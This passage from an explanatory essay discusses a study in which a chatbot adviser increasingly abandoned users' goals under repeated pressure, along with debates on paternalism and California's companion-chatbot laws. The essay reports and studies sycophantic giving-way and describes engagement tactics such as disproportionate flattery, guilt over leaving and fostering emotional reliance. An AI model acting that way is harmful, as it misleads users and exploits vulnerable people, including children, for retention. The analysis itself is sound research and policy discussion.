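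OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the scenarios from a template. Each contains a long-term goal, a conflicting preference, and facts the person doesn't know, such as costs or timelines. Each also gives the chatbot reasons to support the goal and reasons to give in to the preference, such as better user satisfaction and retention.

Kelley and Riedl tested one model, Qwen3 235B, over ten rounds of argument. One copy of the model played the adviser. Another played the user and was told to resist any advice that required effort, play down the difficulties and ask for shortcuts. After each round a third model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether the adviser was still supporting the goal or had moved toward the preference.

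The adviser gave way more as the argument went on, with the odds rising by about 42% each round (a reported coefficient of 0.35). At that rate, a hypothetical adviser that gave way in 10% of first rounds would give way in about 72% of tenth rounds. Telling the adviser about the user's age, income and personality made no significant difference. But the odds of giving way were about 4.6 times as high (a coefficient of 1.53) when the user argued from her own life, describing her family, her feelings and what was at stake for her.

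The result is worrying because people talk to companion chatbots in just this way. But the adviser's instructions described the temptation to agree and asked for a balanced answer that considered the user's immediate concerns as well as her goals. A model told only to help her reach the goal might have resisted longer. The simulated users also never tired or changed their minds, which put the adviser under unusual pressure.

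Personal information had a different effect in another of Kelley and Riedl's tests, in which nine models each gave one answer to requests for personal advice. When given a profile of the user, most models became more likely to question how she had framed her problem. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal details make a chatbot more independent as an adviser and more compliant as a peer, and they count the goal scenarios as peer conversations. This classification is strange, since the instructions describe the chatbot as being there to help a client achieve her goal. The difference may instead come from the ten rounds of pressure in the goal scenarios.

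The benchmark's larger weakness is that in every scenario the goal is right and the preference undermines it, so a chatbot that never changed its advice would score perfectly. Real users sometimes have good reasons to change their plans. A runner with a sore shin should abandon this week's training plan, and someone who took up walking for her health may discover that she would rather swim. A better benchmark would also include such cases and reward the chatbot for telling the two kinds apart.

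### Who decides what counts as progress

GoalPref-Bench can treat the goal as fixed because GPT-4o wrote it. A real person's stated goal is another proxy for what they want. When she knows least about the language, a woman learning Spanish might set the goal "Pass the intermediate exam by June," with only a vague idea of the life she wants to use it in. A chatbot rewarded for progress toward that goal may drill her on exam questions without bringing her any closer to that life. If she drops the exam in April because she has fallen in love with Argentine songs and wants to understand the words, her record will show a failure.

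The company could let the chatbot judge what would be best for her instead of relying on what she says. This would apply Callard's parental model to an adult who could not see what the chatbot was steering her toward. Anyone who objects to an app quietly turning learners into point collectors should also object to its quietly turning them into the kind of people its designers admire.

Anderson and colleagues answer that people choose the mode and the role, that the chatbot must briefly explain any pushback in terms of the user's goals or the evidence, and that the user can always overrule it or switch it off. They concede that some paternalism remains, because default settings, labels and screen design still steer people, and they want companies to have those choices audited.

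These protections work well for someone like the nurse with a Spanish exam to pass, but less well for people whose values are still forming. A learner will most want to overrule her coach on evenings when she is tired and impulsive. If she can do so with one tap, the coach may be little better than a chatbot designed to please her, but a company that makes it take ten minutes is deciding how much resistance is good for her.

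Consent also becomes harder to interpret over time. If the shy man whose companion talked him out of wanting friends were surveyed later, he would answer by standards the chatbot had helped to form, and a longer delay would give it more time to change them. A randomized comparison could reveal this influence. If similar men assigned a different version still wanted friends after a year, the company would know that its chatbot had changed what people wanted, but not which group was better off.

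Denton and colleagues ask developers to state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and according to which values. The researchers don't want to replace people's immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare, since ideas of wellbeing differ between people and cultures. Their proposal would be a real improvement on tracking retention, but developers would still make those choices.

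Lange's approach avoids part of the problem. A trustee can keep her own profits out of a decision without knowing what life would be best for the beneficiary. Likewise, we can say that a retention target should not influence the advice the shy man gets without knowing whether he should go to Friday's quiz. Lange would also require extra justification when a developer changes an assistant mainly because it believes the change is good for users, and alternative settings where possible. But a reviewer choosing between two coaches, both designed without regard to profit, would still need a view about what is good for the man.

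Chatbots trained on user approval already shape what people want without asking them, so leaving things as they are is not neutral. This is the most persuasive reply to the charge that rewarding progress is paternalistic, but it supports asking people openly about their goals more than it supports any particular measure of success. A Spanish-learning app could invite learners every few months to describe in their own words what they now want from the language, and show them what they wrote before. The company would have to avoid counting either a kept or a changed goal as a success.

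### California's rules for chatbots

Lawmakers have so far found it easier to restrict use than to define progress. California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists neither rule among the enacted law's requirements. The law's main provision on prolonged use was a break reminder every three hours for users the operator knew to be minors.

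In the model of impulsive and thoughtful sides, such reminders do the most good where people are least able to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with little value and little pull. If a break screen randomly replaced one video in ten, net value in the second version in the table would rise from 1 to at most about 1.7, with sessions falling from 5 videos to 4.3. In the original version, which was not moreish at all, net value would fall from 4 to about 3.8. A break every three hours probably comes too late for most sessions.

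On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, which replaces the rules for minors. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its main duties begin on July 1, so the old break reminder appears to lapse six months before the new limits start. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, because it defines chatbots by what they can do.

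The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits children under 18 to one hour in a single session and two hours a day with an operator's companion chatbots. Push notifications are off, and so is the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions. These are default settings that only a parent can change. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
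- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- giving praise or flattery out of proportion to the context.

Several of these rules address behaviour that researchers have found in companion apps. A reply like "Leaving already?" would be hard to defend under the first rule, and a companion whose mood depends on paid gifts would come close to breaking the second. The rule on flattery requires more judgment, for example about how much praise a 15-year-old's short story deserves.

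The time limits are easier to enforce but less precise, since they treat an hour spent rehearsing a conversation in Spanish the same as an hour of compliments. Switching off memory also has a drawback, because a chatbot that can't remember Thursday's conversation can't ask on Saturday how the quiz went. The law reduces this problem by allowing a chatbot to keep information it needs for a user's preferences, including educational settings, and by letting users aged 16 and over continue stored conversations if the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.

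The independent audits required by SB 1119 check only whether an operator has complied with the law, and the law's design rules don't specify what a company may reward in training. An operator could obey every time limit and still choose between versions of its chatbot by how many children came back the next day. Lange's reviewers would examine that choice.

On the same day, California took a similar approach to social media with another new law, which requires companies either to stop offering "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, to users under 16 or to keep those users off the platform. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the law defines such features so broadly that it amounts to a ban on social media for that age group, Lecher reported.

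SB 1119 does little for adults. An operator that does not determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, so some adults may be cut off after an hour. Once the operator determines that a user is an adult, SB 1119 lets its chatbot flatter them, ask them to come back tomorrow and tell them they are leaving too soon.
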